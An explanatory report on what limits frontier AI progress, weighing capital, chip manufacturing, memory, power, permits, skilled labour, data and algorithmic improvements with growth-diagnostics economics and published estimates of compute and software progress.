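# What limits the pace of AI progress: regulation, money, computing power, skilled people or ideas

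## What does it mean to say that something limits AI progress?

The most capable AI systems improve from year to year, and the pace depends on their developers' access to specialised chips, electricity, money, skilled people, new methods, data, and legal permission to build and sell. A shortage of any one of these can slow progress. People close to the industry disagree about which shortage matters most at present. The answer matters for policy because a government that wants faster or slower progress achieves little by changing the supply of something that isn't scarce.

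In October 2026 the heads of companies that supply or build AI computing gave conflicting accounts, within ten days, of what was holding it back. Hock Tan, who runs the chip designer Broadcom, told a panel in Singapore on 12 October that his company's biggest constraint would be capital, as Yong reported in *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*. Three days later TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes advanced chips for Nvidia and AMD, told investors that chips were short. It had checked its customers' finances and electricity supply, and demand still exceeded what it could make, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds AI data centres, said on 20 October that power and cooling held back deployment more than chips did. The next day Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called power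 "one of the major bottlenecks". Asianet Newsable's *BE, VRT, VST And Other Power Stocks Rally* reports both remarks. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya went further on 1 November, writing that "Power is THE binding constraint in AI/SI" in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath says power is the real bottleneck in AI, not chips* (2026).

Lobbyists point to regulation instead. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group of technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a state AI bill because it risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment" (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The governor signed the bill. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine how far AI can speed up its own development, and they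 count human labour, data and several separate uses of computing power among the possible bottlenecks.

### Three things "progress" can mean

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because people mean different things by "AI progress". It can mean that the best models get better, so that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) does something no earlier model could. The research group Epoch AI tracks this kind of progress with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score built from many benchmarks. "AI progress" can also mean that developers need less computation to train a model to last year's standard, or that users pay less for the same answer. Finally, it can mean that more firms, hospitals and schools use existing models.

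Cunningham and colleagues make roughly the same distinctions in their equations, with separate variables for AI capabilities, algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires) and economic output. One can change without the others. If capabilities hit a hard ceiling, efficiency could keep accelerating while the best models stopped improving. Models might also become much better at the narrow task of optimising AI code, with little effect on the rest of the economy.

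The trade group's argument, for example, concerns how many businesses use AI. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if those assumptions are right, a state law could slow adoption without delaying the next frontier model. From here on, "progress" on its own means better frontier models.

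### The inputs and how they depend on one another

Compute is the amount of calculation that a developer has available or uses. Training compute goes into the final run or runs that produce a model. Experimental compute goes into trials that do not become a product but help researchers choose methods for those runs. Inference means running a finished model to answer users or do work, and since AI models now do part of the research, some inference is a kind of research labour. Other possible limits are money, skilled people, data, ideas and permission. Ideas are new methods that get more ability out of the same compute. Permission is whether a developer may legally build the data centre, import the chips and release the model.

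None of these produces much progress alone. Money can buy chips only if somebody has made them, and chips can't run without electricity. Researchers produce ideas, but most ideas about training large models are guesses until someone tests them, which takes computing power. Finished models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, but serving customers uses chips that researchers could have used for experiments.

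A teaching page from Stanford models compute itself as a chain of four links (chips, memory, energy and the network that connects them) that grows only as fast as its slowest-growing link. In this model, faster chip production adds nothing as long as energy grows more slowly than chips. The page includes a warning that the model is a teaching toy, and the simplification is severe, because a slow-growing input with plenty of spare capacity does not hold anything back until that capacity runs out. Still, more of a plentiful input does not make up for a missing one, at least where the two have to work together.

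### Binding constraints and how to find one

Development economists have a vocabulary for describing what limits growth. By the early 2000s many poor countries had carried out long lists of recommended reforms, with very uneven results. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, argued that governments should look for the binding constraint instead of working through lists. In their model, each distortion in an economy has a number, λ, that measures how much welfare would rise if the government eased that distortion slightly, leaving aside any knock-on effects. The most binding constraint is the distortion with the largest λ, and easing a distortion whose λ is zero brings no direct gain in welfare.

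The largest λ need not belong to the largest distortion. A country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily, and removing the tax may still do almost nothing for growth, because businesses see little worth investing in and would not borrow anyway. Easing one distortion can also make another worse, and Hausmann and colleagues concede that nobody can work out most of these side effects beforehand. They advise easing the distortion where doing so has the largest direct effect, since side effects are least likely to cancel that out. For AI, the binding constraint is the input whose increase would speed up progress most at the moment.

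Their comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows that having little of something does not prove that the shortage limits growth. Both countries saved little, and workers in both had few years of schooling. But savings were expensive in Brazil, where the real overnight interest rate was above 30 percent in 1998, and educated Brazilians earned some of the highest returns to schooling in Latin America. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of the 16 countries in the comparison, and its banks had so much spare money that they lent it to firms in neighbouring countries. Low savings were therefore not what held El Salvador back. In the same way, a small number of AI researchers does not by itself show that a shortage of researchers limits AI progress.

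Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner's practical guide, *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, followed in 2008. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) explains how its tests apply to skills.

The first is price. If an input is the binding constraint, buyers should be willing to pay an unusually high price for a little more of it. The relevant measure is the shadow price, which is what one more unit would be worth to the buyer, and the invoice price can be a poor guide to it. In Santos and Hani's example, the state sells electricity cheaply but the supply keeps failing, so the real cost to a factory is high. The same difficulty arises with AI hardware whenever a supplier leaves its prices alone and rations its product through a waiting list, because the shortage then causes delays instead of higher prices.

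The second test is whether more of the input changes the outcome. In El Salvador, emigrants began sending home far more money, which gave the country a large new source of savings, but total investment barely changed. Such clear evidence is rare in AI, because a growing developer usually adds chips, staff and money together, so it is hard to tell which of them changed the outcome.

The third test is whether people go to great lengths to get around the shortage. Gas turbines need cast metal parts that take a long time to arrive, and Musk says SpaceX plans to make them itself, which he expects to bring power online 12 to 18 months sooner than competitors. A rocket company would not take on this work unless it badly wanted electricity, so the plan is decent evidence that power limits how fast SpaceX can open data centres. It is weaker evidence that power limits progress in frontier models, because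 it does not show whether the extra data centres would make the models better.

The guide's fourth test is called "camels and hippos". Deserts have camels but no hippos because camels need little water. Similarly, in an economy short of skills, industries that need few skills should do comparatively well. By the same logic, if compute limits AI progress, research that needs little compute should be doing better than research that needs a lot.

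*Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) collects objections to this approach, and two of them apply to AI with some force. First, the method probably works better for getting a stagnant economy moving than for steering one that already grows fast, where the next constraint may matter as much as the present one, though some economists dispute this. Second, it is not obvious that removing one constraint entirely is better than halving two. The first objection is relevant because AI is growing very fast. In Asianet Newsable, Huang describes bottlenecks that keep moving, from silicon wafers to high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip) to components that carry data as light. Hausmann and colleagues saw something similar in the Dominican Republic, which grew quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms. Growth made the country's weak institutions a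 more serious problem, until a banking crisis stopped the growth.

### How easily one input replaces another

How much a shortage slows progress depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when one input can easily replace another. When σ is zero, production needs both inputs in fixed proportion, so any surplus of either goes unused.

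A worked example helps, because the differences are larger than most people expect. Let a laboratory's research output R depend on labour L and experimental compute E:

R = [0.5·L^ρ + 0.5·E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use a function of this family to describe research on better algorithms. In an example where labour (L) and experimental compute (E) both start at 1, R is also 1. Labour then rises to 10, perhaps because AI agents have been added to the research staff, while experimental compute stays at 1.

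If labour and compute are perfect substitutes, ρ is 1 and output is the average of the two, (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5. If σ is 1, output is the square root of L × E, or about 3.2. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. If σ is zero, output equals the smaller input, so the extra workers add nothing.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 2 times the labour | With 10 times | With unlimited labour |
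|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1.5 | 5.5 | no ceiling |
| σ = 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | no ceiling |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| σ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column matters most for arguments about AI that does its own research. When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, and at a σ of 0.5 even an infinite supply of researchers only doubles it. In the first column, where labour doubles, the top three rows are close together, so it would be hard to tell which row describes a laboratory whose staff has never grown much faster than its compute.

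The example also shows how the binding constraint can shift. With σ at 0.5 and both inputs at 1, doubling either one raises output by a third, so both are equally binding. After the tenfold rise in labour, a further doubling of labour adds about 5 percent, while doubling compute adds about 83 percent. Compute has become the binding constraint, even though the amount of compute has not changed.

The value of σ for AI research is disputed, and Whitfill and Wu give arguments for both sides. Researchers with more time can substitute thought for some compute by designing experiments more carefully, dropping unpromising ones and learning more from small trials. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so someone eventually has to run the expensive test. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, from the same data, support opposite conclusions. In their model, ten times the research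 effort can also bring much less than ten times the pace of progress, because people working in parallel may get in each other's way and new ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

The quarrel of October 2026 looks different in this light. Tan of Broadcom also said that the memory shortage might be over in a year and that the shortage of wafers might ease in 2028 or 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *英特爾與博通執行長示警 融資恐成AI發展最大瓶頸*. TSMC was talking about 2027, which it expects to be tighter than 2026. Chips could well be the limit in 2027 and capital a few years later, in which case both companies are right. (Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of Intel, is harder to fit in, having named capital and its cost as the challenge already.)

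What limits progress also depends on whose progress is in question. A single developer that is short of chips can outbid a rival for them, so its limit is money. All developers together cannot buy more chips than the factories make, and if everyone's budget doubled overnight, the main result would be higher chip prices. A university laboratory, which could not afford a frontier training run at any likely price, faces a different limit again. The size of the increase matters too, because getting 10 percent more of an input is different from getting ten times more, as the table shows. Whether chips or talent is the limit can therefore be answered only after specifying for whom, by what date, and how much more of each.

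## How much recent progress came from more computing power, and how much from better methods?

Developers train their largest models with far more compute than they did a few years ago, and they have also learned to get more out of each operation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Results have improved faster since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way. That is a large gain, since only 4 points separated first-placed GPT-6 Astra (166) from third-placed GPT-5.6 Sol (162) in September 2026,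 according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

If compute produced nearly all of this rise, a shortage of chips would soon slow progress at the frontier, but if better methods produced most of it, developers could keep improving their models for some time with the chips they already own.

### Measuring better methods in units of compute

Nobody can observe the quality of methods directly, so researchers express it as compute saved. Suppose a developer needed 10^24 operations last year to train a model to some standard and needs a third of that today. Software progress is then 3 times a year. A run of 10^24 operations today achieves what 3 × 10^24 operations would have achieved with last year's methods, and this larger figure is the run's effective compute:

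effective compute = training compute × accumulated software gain

Because the two factors multiply, their yearly growth rates multiply as well. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each factor can be given a share of the growth.

"Software" here includes the design of the model, the training procedure and the choice of training text. Its contribution is a residual, the improvement left over after counting the compute. Economists measure technical progress in much the same way, as the growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. In both cases, any error in counting the inputs ends up in the residual.

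### The estimates and their methods

For some years the standard figure was 3 times a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each result gives a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word of a standard text. The team started from a known equation that predicts the loss L from the number of adjustable values in the model, N, and the amount of training text, D. They then let both quantities grow, in effect, with the calendar:

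L = A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and A, B, α and β are constants. If a and b are above zero, a later model does better than an earlier one with the same N and D. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so better methods alone make effective compute grow at the rate a + b. After trying about 90 versions of the equation, the team chose one in which effective compute doubles every 8.4 months. This means it grows by a factor of 2.7 each year, which people round to 3.

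The uncertainty about the doubling time was large from the start. The first version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gave a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months. The version that appeared at the NeurIPS conference gives a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months, or growth of about 1.5 to 64 times a year. Epoch AI's summary for general readers, which has the same title, attributes 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in the models' predictions to more compute and training data, and 5 to 40 percent to new algorithms.

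These figures end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out post-training, the later stage that produced the reasoning models, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the newer estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. His essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives his own views. The estimates' central figures range from 3 to 20 times a year. His best guess, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

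Other estimates are more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 6 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a conservative estimate that effective compute grows 10 times a year from all causes, which is less than Epoch AI's compute trend multiplied by even the old figure for software. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that estimates of the rate of software progress differ by an order of magnitude, which makes it the largest source of uncertainty in his model of AI research.

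### Why nobody knows the rate

Estimating software progress requires each model's training compute, its release date, and some measure of its ability. Frontier developers seldom publish training compute. Ability is hard to compare over long periods because models reach the top of a benchmark within a few years, and their scores are then too close to distinguish them.

One way to measure software progress is to fix a level of ability and track the smallest amount of training compute that reaches it over time. With only a handful of models at each level, the results can be absurd. Ho's review for Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, software progress would make training 5^12, or about 244 million, times more compute-efficient each year, which is clearly wrong. The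 difference between two companies' models is weak evidence of how much the whole field improved between their releases.

The alternative is to fit one equation to all the models, as Ho and his co-authors did in 2024, but the result then depends heavily on the equation. They assumed that all developers at a given date were equally good at their work, which is false. Parker Whitfill, an economist who co-wrote the estimates of how easily labour replaces compute, argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Training runs also grew throughout the period, so it is hard to separate the effect of a later date from that of more compute.

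Ho still thinks the rate is several times a year, partly because quite different methods give estimates in that range and partly because of individual cases. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a rate of 2 to 5 times a year.

### Which contributed more

Training compute is growing fivefold a year. If software efficiency grows threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Because the two rates multiply, each one's share of the growth is calculated with logarithms. The share from training compute is ln 5 / ln 15, which is 1.61/2.71, or 59 percent.

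| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 70% |
| 3 times | 15 times | 59% |
| 5 times | 25 times | 50% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 41% |
| 50 times | 250 times | 29% |

Compute contributed more on the old estimate, but methods contributed more on Ho's new one. The two contributed equally if methods improved by a factor of 5 a year. Ho, the best-informed reviewer, can place that factor only between 2 and 50, so it is unclear which contributed more. Developers could narrow the range considerably by publishing the training compute of their models since 2024, as Cunningham and colleagues ask.

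Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured this more directly and attributed much more of the progress to compute. They related the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to each model's training compute, release period and developer. They found that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best early model in their data, and GPT-4.5, the best late one, while methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold.

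Comparing Llama 2 with GPT-4.5 exaggerates the role of compute, though. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a better model, four months before Llama 2. The estimated rise in compute over the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 is 5,000-fold, whereas Epoch AI's trend would give about 13-fold. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outsider's guess. Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without such guesses and found that compute was still the largest factor, but they left out reasoning models. When they put ten of these back in, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale.

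Their result for cheaper models is easier to accept. Over the period, better methods cut the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score on the same test by a factor of 50. Such methods greatly help a firm that wants to match last year's models at a low price, even if the record-holders owe most of their lead to size.

### Gains that grow with scale

These calculations all assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption and found that it fails for the most important method.

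The 2024 estimate implies that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, so the inventions responsible should be identifiable. To find them, the team took a small modern model and removed known improvements one at a time. Most had raised efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the team measured a combined gain of only 7.9. Even after they added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total stayed below 100.

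The team then compared two designs, the LSTM and the Transformer, over a range of sizes. The LSTM, the older design, processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which nearly all language models now use, relates all the words in a passage to each other at once. Ho's review for Epoch AI reports figures from the first version of the paper, in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The revised version gives 7.9 and 29 at two levels of performance. By the first version's figures, the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.6 with every tenfold increase in compute.

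Much of the progress in the "software" column could therefore belong to compute. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018, invented nothing afterwards, and kept increasing their compute fivefold each year, their methods would still appear to improve about twofold each year when measured against the LSTM. If this effect accounts for a factor of 2 in the old estimate of threefold yearly improvement, compute's share of the growth rises from 59 percent to about 85 percent. This calculation is rough and extends the trend far beyond the experiments.

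Gundlach and colleagues also point out that a rate of software progress means little without a stated baseline, because different baselines can give different but equally correct rates. For example, if a series of ever larger Transformers all share one later improvement, their efficiency grows by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM. It doesn't grow at all when measured against a plain Transformer, because the improvement doubles efficiency at every size.

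In the revised paper, the team can account for a 3,360-fold gain up to 2023, or about 2.1 times a year. On a log scale, 88 percent of that gain comes from two changes whose value grows with compute: the Transformer, and a corrected rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, for how much text to use with a model of a given size. If that is right, the limits set by chips and ideas are linked, and developers who ran short of compute would also see slower software progress. They might also overlook good ideas, since a method that helps only in large runs can look mediocre in small ones.

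The reliability of this result depends mostly on the extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments were tiny, with 29 million adjustable values. The runs in the first version used between 10^13 and 10^18 operations, and those with LSTMs stayed under 10^17, but the headline gain of over 20,000 times requires the trend to continue to 10^23. The revised version stops at 1.3 × 10^22, still more than 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM run. A small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimated gain over that distance. The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to enlarge Transformers and never put the same effort into LSTMs. The 2024 data can't settle the matter either, because when Ho and colleagues tried equations that allowed for changing slopes, these fitted about as well as the one they chose.

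The finding also explains recent progress less well than earlier progress. Estimates such as Ho's 10 times a year rest largely on recent models. Nearly all of these are Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain why some are more efficient than others. Ho adds that abilities improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute (the growth rate of 5 times a year is an average since 2020). A method that helps only at larger scale would not produce that improvement. He thinks better data is the more likely cause.

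### Better data

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters should count three sources of progress, compute, algorithms and data, and that much of the progress they credit to algorithms comes from data. He points to Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to the training text. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3's training text included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions close to the tasks that benchmarks measure. Developers also pay heavily for data, and the labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each take in around $1 billion a year.

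Several replies accepted the point but said it changes little, because better data that lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute still counts as progress. A more technical reply noted that both the 2024 study and the LSTM experiments measure a model by its loss on a fixed body of text. Better training data may barely improve that score while greatly improving performance in mathematics or coding, so the factor of 22,000 may include hardly any data progress. A co-author of the LSTM paper replied that the team had never claimed that data accounts for the gap between their total and the older one. In his view, many specific changes had each improved specific abilities, and it is hard to add them up in a single unit.

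Millidge had proposed training an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026) in effect ran this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes a factor of 3.7.

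So Millidge was right about the direction, at least for small models. But the gains from the recipe and the data overlap. Switching from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency about 15-fold, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give 44. The 15-fold gain works out to 1.57 times a year, which is far below every estimate in Ho's review, perhaps because the experiment left out synthetic data and post-training and was too small to show gains that need scale.

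Patel and Han themselves doubt that the ratio holds at the frontier. A small model has little room, so it matters a lot what its developers put in, whereas a very large one can absorb poor text along with the good. They also think that compute savings are the wrong measure of what model design achieved. Much of that research went into keeping huge runs stable and fitting them into memory, and without it developers could not have used the extra compute at all. Nor is the line between data and algorithms sharp, given that the newest text collection in the experiment was made by training a program to pick out useful pages. (Whether the supply of good data will last is a separate matter.)

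### Compute missing from the count

Some gains credited to better methods come from uncounted compute. In distillation, for instance, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, called its teacher. DistilBERT, an early case described in Ho's review for Epoch AI, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities using 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in software because the usual accounts leave out the teacher's compute, even though the small model could not exist without the teacher.

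Reasoning models make it even harder to separate better methods from more computing power. Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that early reasoning training improved results on hard science and mathematics questions about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. This was a real advance in method, but it also made each answer take more compute, because the model first writes out a long chain of reasoning. Training compute figures leave out this extra compute. The jump from 6 to 14 index points a year therefore reflects both a new method and more compute used to answer questions. Developers publish too little about their post-training and inference costs for outsiders to tell how much each contributed.

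## What limits the supply of computing power?

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute, which grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Part of that growth comes from better chips, since a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. The rest, a factor of about 1.7, comes from buyers spending more.

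The money goes to a long chain of suppliers. One company designs the chip, another manufactures it, others make its memory, and someone has to build a data center and secure electricity for it.

### From a design to a finished chip

Nvidia designed the chips that provided over 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest. A factory can repeat one design on any number of wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts chips, so design doesn't limit the number of chips. But nearly all the designs go to the same manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that draw the finest patterns on the wafers.

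TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines make the newest chips from Nvidia and Google. The lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and at around 100 percent from the end of that year, with TSMC postponing maintenance to increase output, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A new plant takes two to four years to build. TSMC had nearly 25 building projects under way in October 2026, as 张 reported in *台积电法说会* (2026), but its second plant in Arizona starts production only in the third quarter of 2027, and another 3-nanometre plant in Taiwan in the first half of 2028.

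TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10 percent a year, as 박 notes. The supply of AI chips could grow much faster because AI companies outbid the makers of phones and computers for existing production lines. In 2025 the four big designers used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic chips (the part of an AI chip that does the calculating), by Epoch AI's estimate. That left plenty of capacity for AI companies to take over, but it is shrinking. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expects AI to use just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). If AI companies then took the remaining 14 percent, their supply from those lines would grow by only about a sixth.

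TSMC next mounts the logic chip beside its memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. This step was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and TSMC has expanded it faster than any other part of the supply chain. TSMC could package roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 two years later. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put capacity at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 for 2027.

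Evidence on the severity of the chip packaging shortage in late 2026 is mixed. In July, the market researcher TrendForce expected the shortfall to narrow from about 20 percent to 10 percent during the year, according to techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026). By October, however, suppliers said that TSMC might raise packaging prices by up to 20 percent and that packaging machines were taking as long as eight months to arrive. Nvidia's newer chips also take several times longer to test than its previous generation.

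High-bandwidth memory comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Each gigabyte uses three to four times as much wafer area as ordinary memory, and each new AI chip needs more. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the earlier H200. Samsung has already allocated its entire 2027 output of the newest type and expects the shortage to worsen that year and last into 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). SK Hynix expects a shortage through 2030, as Ganglani reported in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). One of its new plants, a $13 billion project, will not start operating until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

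Long-term contracts cover more than half of SK Hynix's memory capacity for 2027 and 2028, and 60 to 70 percent of Samsung's. These contracts are better evidence of a shortage than memory companies' own forecasts, because predicting a shortage helps those companies keep their prices up.

The shortage is due in good part to past investment decisions. During the pandemic, chip buyers placed duplicate orders to make sure they got some chips, and manufacturers who built plants to meet those orders ended up with idle capacity. Memory makers have been through many such cycles, and bankruptcies have reduced the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. CNAS found that TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the rush for AI chips. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, according to Focus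 Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), but most of the plants this pays for will open too late to ease the shortage in 2026 or 2027.

### From a finished chip to a running data centre

A data centre with a gigawatt of power takes about 2.1 years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate. Each AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, so a gigawatt supports somewhat fewer than a million of them once the cooling has taken its share. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that now serves as a standard unit.)

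Several data-centre executives told a forum in New Delhi on 13 October 2026 that electricity and skilled labour, rather than chips, now limited the pace of construction. Abhijit Dubey, the chief executive of NTT Data, said there that an electrician in the United States earns about $200,000 and that finding the right equipment can take up to 42 weeks (Stan, 2026, *Data centre firms say the AI bottleneck is now power and labour*). High pay is consistent with a shortage of electricians. The 42 weeks is still less than half the time it takes to build a chip plant.

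Waits for a grid connection can be much longer. Sampsa Samila, an academic at IESE Business School, argues in Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?* that the world has enough energy but lacks reliable capacity where and when it is needed. A new connection takes about a decade in Amsterdam, and Frankfurt is waiting until the 2030s for upgrades. Denmark's grid operator stopped accepting new connections in March 2026, when the projects in the queue had a combined demand of about 60 gigawatts, compared with a national peak demand of about 7 gigawatts.

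Permits and local opposition have also held up large projects. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) describes three cases. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply Oracle's Project Jupiter, and Oracle issued a legal notice to protect itself financially in case of delay or cancellation. Google halted work on two data centres in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review, and permit delays have put a Microsoft project in Michigan in doubt. Scotland's governing party voted to freeze all new data centres, but ministers had not yet decided whether to act on the resolution. According to the party's resolution, the 24 very large projects in planning would together draw more than 1.5 times Scotland's peak electricity demand. Any very large factory would face similar problems with land, pipelines and electricity.

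Nobody seems to have counted the projects that opponents or regulators have stopped. The closest figure is a Goldman Sachs estimate, also in The Week, that only half of the planned capacity may get built in the near term. That doesn't mean construction will run at half speed, because many of the plans were never likely to be built. Denmark's queue is more than eight times national demand, so not every project in it can be serious, and first-time developers are behind almost half of the American pipeline. The number of finished chips waiting for a building would be a better measure of the damage, but Asa Fitch, a journalist quoted in The Week, suspects that even chipmakers don't know it.

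### Can training compute keep growing fivefold?

If the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest training runs grow fivefold, the share of the world's chip time those runs need doubles each year. After three years they would need eight times their present share. This can continue for a while because developers still have some room to increase that share.

The leading AI developers can increase their computing power faster than the world total grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of working AI chips at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

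Training runs have also been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. A developer with four times the chips and runs 1.4 times as long can increase its training compute 5.6-fold without taking chips away from customers or experiments. On these figures, more chips and longer runs are enough to explain the fivefold trend.

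Neither source can last. If training runs keep lengthening at the present rate, the longest would take a year around 2029, with a 90 percent interval from 2026 to 2036. Much longer runs make little sense, because a competitor who starts later, with better chips and methods, can finish first. The developers' share of chips is also limited. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies with 20 percent of the world's compute quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, and they reach about 80 percent within five years. At the 2.6-fold annual growth in total compute that Epoch AI has reported more recently, they would reach that share in little more than three years.

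After that, developers could still move chips from other uses into the final training runs. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments, not final runs. But taking chips from customers would reduce the revenue that pays for the next chips, and taking them from experiments would slow the development of new methods. To keep up fourfold growth by buying more chips, the industry would have to more than double its AI spending every year, starting from about a trillion dollars.

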